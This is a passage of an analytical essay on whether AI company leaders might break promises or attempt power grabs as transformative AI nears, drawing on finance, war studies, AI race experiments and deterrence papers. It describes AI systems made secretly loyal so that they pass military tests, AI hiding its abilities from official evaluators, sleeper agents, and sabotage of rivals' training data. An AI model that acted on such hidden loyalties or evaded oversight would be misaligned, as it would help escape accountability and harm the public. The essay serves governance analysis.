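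The leader of a failing AI company could also loot it, for example by selling shares before investors learned of the trouble. That would cheat the investors, but it wouldn't require the leader to release a dangerous system or permanently escape the courts. Gambling is the greater danger to the public because a gambler wants the risky project to go ahead.

### Whether failing companies take more risk

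Evidence from other industries is mixed. Companies usually postpone investment when the future is very uncertain, because waiting may prevent an expensive mistake. *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (Eisdorfer, 2008) used 40 years of data and found that distressed firms instead invested more when uncertainty was high. Their investments also created less value at such times, as one would expect if the owners were betting with the creditors' money.

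Andrade and Kaplan (1998), in contrast, found that firms did not make riskier investments as they became distressed. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, reached the same conclusion using an unusually direct measure of risk. Gilje studied 184 oil and gas companies, which can drill exploratory wells to search for new reserves or development wells where they know there is oil. In this sample, 26.4 percent of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4.3 percent of development wells.

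In years when a company's debt burden was in the top quarter of the sample, the share of its investment that went to exploration was 21.6 percent lower relative to the average. The share also fell in the years before a bankruptcy. Poor investment might have caused the distress, rather than the distress making companies cautious, so Gilje also examined commodity-price shocks in 1998 and 2008, which raised some companies' debt burdens much more than others'. The companies hit harder cut exploration relative to the rest.

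Lenders seem to have been part of the reason for the cuts, which were largest at companies that had borrowed from banks, had to repay soon, or had accepted stricter financial conditions in their loan agreements. None of these agreements limited exploration directly, but a bank could intervene if a company broke a financial condition. Gilje also suggests that companies wanted a good reputation with lenders so they could borrow again.

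*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019), a study of industrial firms after hurricanes, helps to reconcile the two sets of findings. Moderately distressed firms moved money into risky, low-value lines of business. Highly distressed firms did not, even though their owners had the strongest motive to gamble, because the firms had broken their loan conditions and creditors had gained control.

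If AI companies follow this pattern, the most dangerous stage comes when a leader expects to fail but investors and regulators have not yet stepped in. Outsiders may recognise this stage late, because a leader may know for months that a rival's unreleased system is better without showing any sign of distress as clear as a missed loan payment.

### Leaders who expect removal

The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied the same idea to war in 1994, and argued that a head of government who faces removal may start or prolong a war that the country would do better to avoid. Victory might save the leader's job, while soldiers and taxpayers bear most of the losses from defeat.

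In *War and Punishment* (2000), a study of how the First World War ended, Hein Goemans argued that the punishment a leader expects also matters. In some partly repressive regimes, including imperial Germany, rulers could expect exile, prison or death after even a moderate defeat. A disastrous defeat would hardly be worse for them, so they had reason to fight on for a victory large enough to save them. Their position was like that of the firm's owners, who get nothing whether the firm ends up with 95 or 40.

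The same reasoning affects when a leader would attempt a decisive move. In the earlier example, where success was worth 100 and failure −50, an attempt with a chance p of success was worth 150p − 50. The attempt is worthwhile when this value exceeds what the leader can expect without it.

| What the leader expects without an attempt | Value to the leader | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
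| Lasting honest dealing | 30 | 0.53 |
| A smaller role under government control | 10 | 0.40 |
| Dismissal with no further penalty | 0 | 0.33 |
| Dismissal and prosecution for earlier misconduct | −40 | 0.07 |

In the last case, the leader already expects most of the punishment that a failed attempt would bring, so the attempt adds little risk. Harsh penalties for lesser offences can therefore weaken the deterrent against the worst one. A dismissed leader who could keep a fortune and a respected place in the industry would have more to lose.

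A leader with a motive to gamble also needs the means. The head of a company far behind its rivals may be desperate but have no system capable of a decisive move. The head of the most advanced company may have such a system but no reason to risk a strong position. If they expect to lose control of the company, however, they could have both the motive and the means.

### Falling behind in an AI race

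A company that is behind can also make a less dramatic gamble by skipping safety work. Suppose two companies are racing for a prize of 100, and a shortcut would raise either company's chance of winning by five percentage points. The shortcut would also create a 10 percent risk of a disaster that harms the public and leaves the company with nothing. A company with an 80 percent chance of winning would lower its expected prize from 80 to 0.9 × 85 = 76.5 by taking the shortcut. A company with a 20 percent chance would raise its expected prize from 20 to 0.9 × 25 = 22.5.

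Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid 1.4 more that round whatever the rival did. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

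The player ahead at the end won 100, and tied players shared the prize. A setback could then wipe out everything a winner or tied player had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the experimental group. A player who lost the race faced no setback and kept the small payments from each round, so someone far behind had little to lose by taking risks.

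The group with a 90 percent maximum chose Unsafe at almost the same rate as the group with a 60 percent maximum, although Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often with the higher maximum. A separate test of people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

The payoffs may explain part of the first result. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win, and even with the 90 percent maximum it carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback. A player who made that choice could expect about 99, compared with 59 if both players always chose Safe and tied. The higher maximum therefore carried a severe penalty for habitual risk-taking but gave players little reason to avoid a single risk to get ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a 10 percent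 maximum later, and their paper is inconsistent about whether its members chose Unsafe more or less often than the others.

They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 people. The strongest involved the rival's last move. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

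Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal. The experiment better supports the idea that people respond to a rival's recklessness with their own, which can make a race dangerous even if nobody is desperate.

#### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the race and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and most behaved much more uniformly than people did.

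The models also differed in how they responded to falling behind. In races with three to five players and no special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84 and 87 percent. When the prompt described GPT-5-nano's company executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time in the lead and 50 percent in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect the pattern reversed because frequent Unsafe choices had put the model in the lead.

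Changing the instructions to describe the executive as the most risk-seeking rather than the most cautious raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and doubt that a plausible move shows that a model understands the game. When they tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. Simulated races are therefore a poor substitute for evidence about human leaders. The results also suggest that a leader who asked an AI system whether to take a risk could get very different advice depending on the model and the wording of the question.

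### The fear that a rival will move first

A leader who is not behind may still gamble if waiting seems likely to let someone else win. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models this fear as a race between two states to deploy artificial general intelligence. In real options theory, which puts a value on being able to postpone an investment, it is normally better to wait when the outcome is very uncertain. In Tan's model, waiting loses its value because the first to deploy wins the whole prize and a disaster would ruin both sides, whoever caused it.

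Suppose the prize is worth 100, a disaster would cost each side 500, and the chance of a disaster is 0.5 whichever side deploys first. Then:

- Deploying first is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 500 = −200.
- Letting the rival deploy first is worth 0 − 0.5 × 500 = −250.

The expected loss from disaster, 250, appears in both lines, so it cancels out. Each side prefers to deploy first, although both would be better off with the payoff of zero they would get if neither deployed. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rivals rush into a project even though each expects to end up worse off. The danger doesn't deter them because neither can avoid it by holding back. Tan argues that smaller disasters along the way would not stop the race either, since the winner would still take everything.

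A leader who distrusts the rival has a stronger reason to hurry. If the leader expects a 0.4 chance of disaster from deploying first and a 0.6 chance if the rival does, going first is worth −140 and waiting is worth −300, so the advantage of going first rises from 50 to 160. A leader need not be selfish to have this motive, and Tan interprets public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of it.

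The result depends heavily on what each side believes about the other. In the first example, a side that waits loses 250 only if the rival goes ahead, so if the chance of that is below 0.8, waiting is better than going first, which is worth −200. Reliable information about a rival's plans could therefore prevent a race that fear alone would start. The result also depends on haste not adding to the danger, because only then is the expected loss from disaster the same whichever side deploys. If deploying first meant a 0.6 chance of disaster, while the rival's later deployment would mean 0.5, going first would be worth −260, and waiting would be better even if the rival were certain to go ahead.

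Tan also proposes leaving the second side something worth having, or making whoever causes a disaster bear a private loss as well as the shared one. In the first example, an extra loss of more than 100 for the second side would be enough. But someone would have to be able to impose that loss after the disaster, and a leader who expected nobody to be left who could do so would ignore the threat.

### A leader whose window is closing

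The rival in such a race can also be a government about to take control. The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, published a fictional account of a chief executive in this position. His company leads the field, and he expects officials to realise soon how powerful its systems are. They might then nationalise the company, regulate it out of existence or use its AI for their own political purposes. As calls for oversight grow, he feels that he is running out of time to act. Because he wants a good future for humanity and also likes being in control, he decides to secure power first and work out later whether to use it.

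Unlike the owners of a bankrupt firm, he would probably remain rich and keep some influence if he did nothing. He gambles because he finds losing control intolerable, so oversight that most people would consider moderate looks to him like defeat. Partners who judge a leader's temptation by salary or share price could miss this. If officials announce a takeover months in advance, they also give such a leader a motive to gamble while he still has the means, an interval he would not have if controls took effect at once.

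The story illustrates a motive but isn't evidence that any real executive has it. It assumes that its character is hungry for power and leaves readers to decide how doubtful that is. It also assumes that his company has a commanding lead, that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, and that other people can't reliably check what those goals are.

Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2 to 20 percent chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator, assuming AI systems do not themselves take over. If the chance of avoiding an AI takeover were even, the overall probability would be 1 to 10 percent. The figures would be higher if they included small groups as well as single leaders. These estimates are one team's guesses, and its members disagree by as much as a factor of ten.

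The paper also describes a risk that could deter such a leader. To an outside observer, an AI system that loyally helps him would look the same as one that is using him and will turn on him later. He can't inspect its goals either, so he would need to be unreasonably confident of its loyalty to rely on it. A leader who feared losing everything to the government might take that chance, but one who expected to keep a comfortable position would have much more to lose by trusting the system.

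## Whether anyone able to punish remains after transformative AI

Transformative AI would not by definition put technology leaders beyond punishment. Factory owners still faced courts, competitors and strikes after the industrial revolution. Whether AI would protect leaders from punishment depends on how it affects each party that can punish them now.

### What a sanction needs

A sanctioning partner will punish a leader only if it knows what the leader did, can make the leader suffer for it, and still wants to. Suppose a regulator has a 0.9 chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all three is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the leader hides things better and the chance of discovery falls to 0.1, the overall chance falls to about 0.08, with the other two chances unchanged.

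People who study deterrence between states use a similar test. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay on whether states could deter each other from building dangerous AI, lists conditions that include a forbidden act that others can monitor and a credible ability and will to respond. The penalty must also outweigh the gain, and the state being deterred must care about what it gains and loses.

A leader with very advanced AI might defeat these requirements in different ways for different parties.

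| Sanctioning partner | What could keep it from knowing | What could leave it unable to act | What could make it unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | AI that hides its abilities during official tests | Weapons that obey the leader | Dependence on the company's AI, or officials who share in the plan |
| Courts | Deleted or falsified records | Police who no longer enforce rulings | Judges who owe the leader their jobs |
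| Rival companies | Secret internal models | A lead too large to close | A share of the prize |
| Staff and suppliers | Plans that only AI systems see | AI workers, and chips already delivered | Company shares, or fear |
| The public | Censorship and propaganda | AI that keeps the economy running during a strike | Gratitude for new wealth |
| AI systems | Orders that conceal their purpose | Other systems that do the work instead | Training that makes them loyal to the leader |

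AI systems are unusual in this list because they have no permits or money to withhold. But a system that carries out a leader's orders may learn of a plan before any official does, and it could report the plan or refuse to help. Its refusal would not depend on later dealings with the leader, so a final-period effect wouldn't weaken it.

To escape punishment, the leader must defeat at least one requirement for every party strong enough to act alone. If each of the six independently had a 30 percent chance of remaining a threat, the leader would escape them all about 12 percent of the time. But these chances are linked, because whoever controls the army and police can stop courts from enforcing rulings, shut down rival companies and break up protests. Gaining that control could therefore remove several threats at once.

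### When a ruler no longer needs other people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case that punishers could disappear, in *AI-enabled coups*. They argue that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Fully autonomous weapons would remove that obstacle. The weapons wouldn't have to replace the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

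Davidson and his co-authors describe four ways to gain control of enough military AI:

- A head of state or general could get the army to deploy systems that obey one person.
- A developer could make the army's systems secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command.
- A group with much better hacking tools than anyone else could take over systems that the army already uses.
- A small group could secretly build its own autonomous weapons.

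The head of an AI company is especially well placed to make AI systems secretly loyal to that person. The leader could replace researchers with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, and the army would eventually buy a system that has it. The army might test that system carefully and still find nothing, because the systems that built it also worked on getting it through the tests. If one company is far ahead, there may be nobody else with the skill to check its work.

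This plan would leave two requirements unmet, because officials wouldn't discover the loyalty until they no longer controlled the weapons needed to respond. AI workers could also keep factories and offices running through a general strike, leaving an angry public much less able to act.

The leader's human allies would be in danger too. Davidson and his co-authors warn that a successful ruler could replace even close supporters with AI. Allies who foresee this have little reason to help, because a ruler whom nobody can punish can't make a binding promise to reward them. They face the same problem as the regulator in the last year of the permit game. A leader would therefore have trouble recruiting people who understood that the coup would make them unnecessary, and would need to deceive recruits or rely on AI from the start.

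This requires AI well beyond the systems of April 2025, when the report appeared. Researchers had already trained "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their goals until they can act on them, but Davidson and his co-authors thought it would be very difficult at that time to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing. They expect automated research to make it easier. Detection may also improve, and they don't claim to know which will improve faster. Their scenarios show how a leader could escape punishment, but not how likely that is.

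### How large a lead would be decisive

The other way to escape punishment is to become too powerful for anyone to resist, by gaining what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a country that leads in AI could reassure others, defines the term as the ability to get one's way "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely.

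A leader's incentives depend on whether dominance lasts. Suppose a leader is certain to take power and collect 10 a year, but will lose it after five years and then suffer the same penalty of 50 as before. With δ at 0.9, the five years of power are worth about 41 today and the penalty subtracts about 30, leaving 11. Lasting honesty is worth 30, so the leader would have to stay in power for at least eight years to do better.

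Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first company or country to build AGI would get such an advantage. A small lead may not be enough, as noted earlier: a system at ability level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a large lead may be hard to get:

- Pushing the frontier forward may get harder with each step, while those behind can learn from the leader's models.
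- Military strength depends partly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to manufacture.
- Rival states can steal a finished model. On a five-level scale of security, where level five can stop the most capable states, experts generally placed AI companies at two or three.
- A state that fears domination may sabotage or attack the leading project.

An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly designs better AI, might still create a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this but reply that someone must keep control of the system to benefit from it, and that very fast progress makes losing control more likely.

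Davidson and his co-authors are less confident that rivals would keep up with the front-runner. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and a gap of months would matter much more once AI did most of the research. The front-runner could then buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage them. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Few companies could therefore compete at the front, but none of the three had kept the others from reaching it.

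Part of this disagreement is about whom the leader has to beat. World domination requires a lead over every country and company, while a coup requires only enough force to take over one state. A rival company with equally good AI might be unable to stop a coup, or might not learn of it in time. Davidson and his co-authors therefore think the risk of a coup would be serious even if several companies had similarly capable AI, and significantly higher if one company were ahead.

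#### Whether winning is worth the risk

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing to AGI is not in anyone's interest, even the likely winner's. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of a race have in mind, then change two of the payoffs.

| Assumption | Both hold back | One side races alone | The side left behind | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A race is fairly safe and the winner dominates | 3 each | 4 | 0 | 2 each |
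| A race brings severe risks | 3 each | 4 | 0 | 1 each |
| The winner may also fail to dominate | 3 each | 3 | 0 | 1 each |

They warn readers not to rely much on the numbers beyond their order. Even so, in the last row, racing is never worse for a side than holding back, and it is better if the other side races. The case against racing therefore depends on their claim that holding back makes the other side less likely to race. With these payoffs, if the other side would race with probability 0.9 against a racing opponent, holding back is better only if it lowers that probability below 0.6.

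The payoffs are also defined for countries rather than individual leaders. A chief executive who would personally rule after a successful race might value being the sole winner far more than the country does, while sharing the risk of disaster with everyone else.

### What governments can still do

Suppose one company builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. To be safe from a dangerous or hostile system built elsewhere a month later, it would have to stop everyone else on Earth from building one, which would mean overruling every government. Governments would have strong reasons to intervene before that happened, and they have armies, police and legal authority over the company's buildings, bank accounts and staff. Some predictions about AI overlook this by treating companies as the only players.

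A leader who took over one country would still face the others. Suppose a leader has a 0.8 chance of seizing the home government and, after that, a 0.6 chance that no foreign power intervenes successfully. The chance of escaping punishment is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The leader in the earlier example needs a chance of at least 0.53 to gain from dishonesty, so the foreign threat is enough to make honesty the better choice.

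Governments lack knowledge more than they lack the ability to punish. According to Davidson and his co-authors, no rule in April 2025 required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do. A government can't arrest a leader for a plan it hasn't discovered, and it may overestimate how much time it has left to act.

Some of a government's present influence also depends on future dealings. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House asked Anthropic to hold back a model, though it had no specific legal authority to block it. Anthropic could in theory have refused, and the government's leverage was the threat of a worse relationship. The former White House adviser Dean Ball called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". A company that expects to need the government for years will usually comply with such a request.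 A leader who expects to escape the government's reach next month lacks that incentive. A court order that police can enforce would still matter until the leader had actually escaped.

A head of state, like a company leader, may attempt a coup, but the argument from state power also tends to rest on the assumption that the state is one actor with one interest. A president who controlled loyal military AI could escape accountability to courts, voters and the legislature, and could protect a company leader who had helped. State power would then restrain company leaders only when they acted against the president, and the last-period effect on the president might be more worrying than the effect on company leaders.

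A country's victory in an AI race wouldn't by itself protect the company leader who made it possible from punishment. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a state with a decisive advantage could forcibly stop every other AI programme and make its own dominance permanent. A company leader in that country would have no foreign rivals left to fear but would face a home government stronger than any before it. The leader could escape punishment only by controlling that government or having its protection. According to the same paper, it is unclear whether the winning state would stay stable internally, partly because an engineer or hacker might have hidden a backdoor in its AI.

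### Sabotage by rival states

Foreign governments may act before anyone wins the race to transformative AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project if it seems close to giving that rival control of the world. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the strongest AI powers.

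A worried state would start with spying. It might then secretly corrupt training data, attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a company could protect itself by building its data centres underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and saboteurs could strike before it was finished.

They also distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat others in most conflicts but would still fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear them. Only a strategic monopoly would put a leader beyond the reach of nuclear-armed states, so a leader could gain a great deal of power and still be open to punishment.

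Foreign states would certainly have the will to act if they expected to be dominated. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that their fear may grow even if nobody knows whether a decisive advantage is technically possible. That fear could deter a leader who was able to escape punishment, but it could also lead a state to attack a company that posed no threat of domination.

#### Whether the threat would work

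Critics doubt that states could recognise when to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing the line at fully automated AI research. According to the MIRI essay, this is about as late as anyone could react, and companies approach it through many small improvements, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Foreign spies would have to judge systems whose abilities often surprise even their developers.

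Sabotage may also only delay a project. The developers of a damaged model can return to a saved copy, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises described in the MIRI essay, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress but never stopped it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips will eventually make large data centres less necessary, so attacks on them would work only for a while.

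Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as it would if a rival destroyed it, which weakens the incentive to give up. Suppose success is worth 100 and rivals stop nine projects out of ten. Continuing is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and giving up is worth nothing, so the threat of sabotage doesn't deter. Giving up would be better if every stopped project also brought a separate penalty of more than about 11. If sabotage worked only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 100.

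Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that the threat is useful even when it doesn't stop a project, because it forces a determined rival to spend money on protection and reveals that rival's intentions. They note that most forecasts expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that vague threats can deter. For example, no enemy has shut down the US power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly what would trigger a nuclear response.

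Even if MAIM works between states, it is a poor substitute for reputation as a restraint on company leaders. Foreign states would attack a project because of what its AI could do, so its leader would gain no protection by keeping promises. As with the worried regulator discussed earlier, a measure that reduces the reward for honesty but does little to prevent a decisive move can make attempting one more attractive. The threat of sabotage encourages honesty only if states spare companies that let them inspect what they are building, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

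### If change comes slowly

All of these arguments assume a short period in which someone could gain overwhelming power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that assumption. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI affects society when people deploy it, and that many steps separate a new ability from its use. Developers have to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. In lecture slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to take decades.

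Narayanan and Kapoor think most delays in adopting AI arise outside the technology, so AI could not remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from failing to replace it is obvious. Each delay gives governments, customers and courts another chance to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep progressing, and they compare it with electricity. But if their argument is right, any single action is unlikely to leave everyone else unable to respond.

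Slow adoption would close some of the routes to a coup. Three of the four military routes that Davidson and his co-authors describe require an army that has already deployed autonomous weapons widely. The fourth is to build a secret private force, which would need factories and materials that are hard to hide. AI could still help someone plan a traditional coup, but that person would need human soldiers and officials, who could refuse.

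In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that gradual effects do not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. A company could also use a powerful system internally long before the rest of society adopted anything like it. The delays that slow adoption in hospitals and airports would also slow it in regulatory agencies and courts. A company with advanced AI might then face investigators who still worked by hand and who would be able and willing to punish misconduct but less likely to discover it.

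Those able to punish a leader can lose that power gradually, without any decisive move. An army might automate one unit at a time, a government might come to depend on one supplier, and a company might replace a few more employees each year. A leader could take part in all this while keeping every promise. By the time partners realised they could no longer punish the leader, their last chance to do so might have passed years earlier. However, they would have had many chances before then, each in an ordinary round of a continuing relationship.

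### Misconduct that comes to light later

Advanced AI could also make punishment more likely by helping investigators. A future system might read all the messages a company ever sent, compare them with financial and computer records, and find a lie that human auditors had missed. Misconduct that seems undetectable today could be discovered after transformative AI arrives.

Similarly, officers of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, expected to control their files for good but lost them because the state collapsed. They tore up many files by hand in the state's last months. Archivists have since pieced some of them together, partly with software, and people have used the surviving archive to find out who informed on them.

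If a leader expects courts to survive, the prospect of later discovery means that short timelines strengthen the incentive to be honest, reversing their usual effect. Suppose a breach brings the leader 7 more than honesty would this year, and partners don't notice it. When better AI arrives, investigators have a 0.6 chance of discovering the breach, and the discount factor δ is 0.9.

| When better investigative AI arrives | What a penalty of 1 is worth today, allowing for the chance of discovery | Penalty needed to deter the breach |
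|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 0.44 | 16 |
| In 10 years | 0.21 | 33 |

If transformative AI arrives early, misconduct will be discovered sooner, which makes the threat of discovery a stronger deterrent. Short timelines can therefore weaken or strengthen a leader's restraint, depending on whether the leader thinks the courts will survive.

Leaders could still escape punishment. A careful leader can avoid creating records, legal time limits can prevent prosecution, and convincing AI forgeries may make genuine evidence easier to deny. People may also lose interest in old offences if AI has made nearly everyone richer.

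The prospect of later punishment can also become dangerous once a leader has committed an offense. Fear of discovery gives a leader a reason to tell a regulator the truth, but a leader who has already lied has a reason to make sure that no independent court exists when the investigators arrive. As with leaders who expect removal, the prospect of prosecution can make a much riskier attempt to seize power worthwhile. Lighter penalties for people who confess early would preserve some of the deterrent while giving offenders an alternative to seizing power.

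### How leaders want to be remembered

Leaders can care how they will be remembered after their dealings with others end, and even after they die, but this concern doesn't always favour restraint. George Washington and Napoleon both cared about their place in history. Washington gave up command of his army in 1783, when Congress had little power to make him, while Napoleon crowned himself emperor. A leader of an AI company might want to be remembered for keeping a promise, or for ending disease and war.

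The effect on a decisive move depends on which of these the leader expects. In the usual example, lasting honesty is worth 30, success 100 and failure −50. Suppose the leader also values being remembered as honest at 60.

| How the leader expects people to remember a successful seizure of power | Value of that memory to the leader | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| As a betrayal | 0 | 0.93 |
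| As well as they would remember honesty | 60 | 0.67 |
| As the rescue of humanity | 120 | 0.52 |

A leader who doesn't care about legacy needs a chance of 0.53. A leader who expects to be condemned is much harder to tempt, while one who expects to be seen as a rescuer is about as easy to tempt as one who doesn't care about legacy.

A successful ruler could also control schools, archives and the press. That would remove the reputational restraint on a leader who only wants praise, but not on one who wants to deserve it, because praise from people who are afraid to criticise would mean very little to the second. Outsiders usually can't tell which motive a leader has, since both kinds talk about history and behave well while free people are watching.

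### Where the last-period argument holds

The answer depends on how AI distributes power, and in particular on whether the person who gains it is the company leader.

| World | Who can still punish a company leader | Whether a last decisive move is possible |
|---|---|---|
| The leader personally dominates | Nobody | Yes |
| One state dominates | That state's government and courts | Only if the leader controls the state or has its protection |
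| Several companies and states are nearly equal | The home government, rivals and foreign states | Only if the leader can seize a country and outsiders cannot or will not intervene |
| AI spreads slowly | Nearly everyone who can do so now | Very unlikely as a single act, though punishers may weaken over time |

The argument holds fully only in the first of these worlds, and even there the leader's own AI might turn against the leader. If several actors are nearly equal, a company leader who breaks a promise usually has to deal with the same parties the next day, as in any repeated game. A coup inside one country is an exception, because rivals' equally good AI may do nothing to prevent it. If AI spreads slowly, leaders will still retire, companies will still fail, and executives may still misbehave as those endings approach, but for reasons that existed before AI.

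A leader doesn't know in advance how far ahead the company will be or how quickly AI will spread. Suppose an attempt would have a 0.9 chance of success if the company turns out to be far ahead of everyone, 0.3 if rivals are nearly equal and 0.05 if AI spreads slowly. A leader who thinks these cases are 50, 30 and 20 percent likely has a 0.55 expected chance of success, just above the 0.53 needed. If the leader instead thinks the first two cases are each 40 percent likely, the chance falls to 0.49 and honesty becomes the better choice. Rivals can therefore restrain a leader by being close behind, but only if the leader knows that they are. A company that hides its progress to protect its secrets may make a competitor's leader more willing to make an attempt.

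## What AI companies' conduct since 2023 shows

If the last-period argument applies to the leaders of AI companies, their concern for reputation should fade as they come to expect transformative AI soon. OpenAI promised the opposite in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), writing that it was becoming more cautious about creating and releasing models as its models got closer to AGI. Since then, OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, have loosened some of their promises but have also held back valuable systems. To judge whether restraint has weakened, it helps to know first what the leaders believe about the endpoint.

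### What the leaders expect

The most revealing private record is a set of emails from September 2017, when OpenAI's founders were negotiating with Elon Musk over control of a planned for-profit company. OpenAI published them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), during Musk's later lawsuit. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", although he expected his influence to fall to 25 percent if the board grew to sixteen members.

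Two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, replied that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had said that he didn't want to control AGI in the end, but they feared that he would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary" once the company made real progress. They could believe he was sincere and still worry that he might act differently when he had much more to gain.

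They also expected the threat of leaving to lose its force as a sanction. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power, but they disagreed because a company on track to AGI would be much more important than any individual.

The email also shows that the shadow of the future can discourage people from challenging a leader. Sutskever and Brockman admitted they had kept quiet about their concerns because they feared harming the relationship. The prospect of a financial return in two or three years had also kept them from pressing Musk on control.

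Sutskever and Brockman's email came out through OpenAI's litigation with Musk, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, so they probably weren't writing for the public. OpenAI had a case to win and chose which emails to publish, but this one doesn't flatter its present chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* points out that they told Altman they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

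At OpenAI, the belief that AGI could be near dates back to at least 2017. In July of that year, Sutskever thought computers might be powerful enough for AGI in as little as four years, and that finding the right algorithm would take another two to four years. On that estimate, AGI could arrive in about 2023 to 2025. If conduct has changed since 2023, it can't simply be because leaders have begun to expect AGI soon, though they may now expect it with more confidence.

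heise online's *Investments are donations* reports that OpenAI's website advised investors to treat their money as a donation, because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. If OpenAI meant this, it expected investors to lose much of their power to reward or punish it after AGI. It still needed them until then. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* repeated the warning while SoftBank was leading a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. Such a blunt warning may also protect a company from disappointed investors in court, whether or not its leaders believe it.

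A leader could still have reason to deal honestly even if money stopped mattering. Suppose honest dealing brings benefits of 3 a year, with 2 from money, which loses its value when transformative AI arrives, and 1 from things that last, such as staying out of prison. With a two-year median forecast for that arrival and an interest rate of 5 percent, the money is worth about 6 today and the lasting benefits are worth 21. The total of 27 is far more than the 10 from a breach. If all the benefits ended when transformative AI arrived, honesty would be worth only about 9, slightly less than the breach.

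In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. He worried that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and he wanted an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

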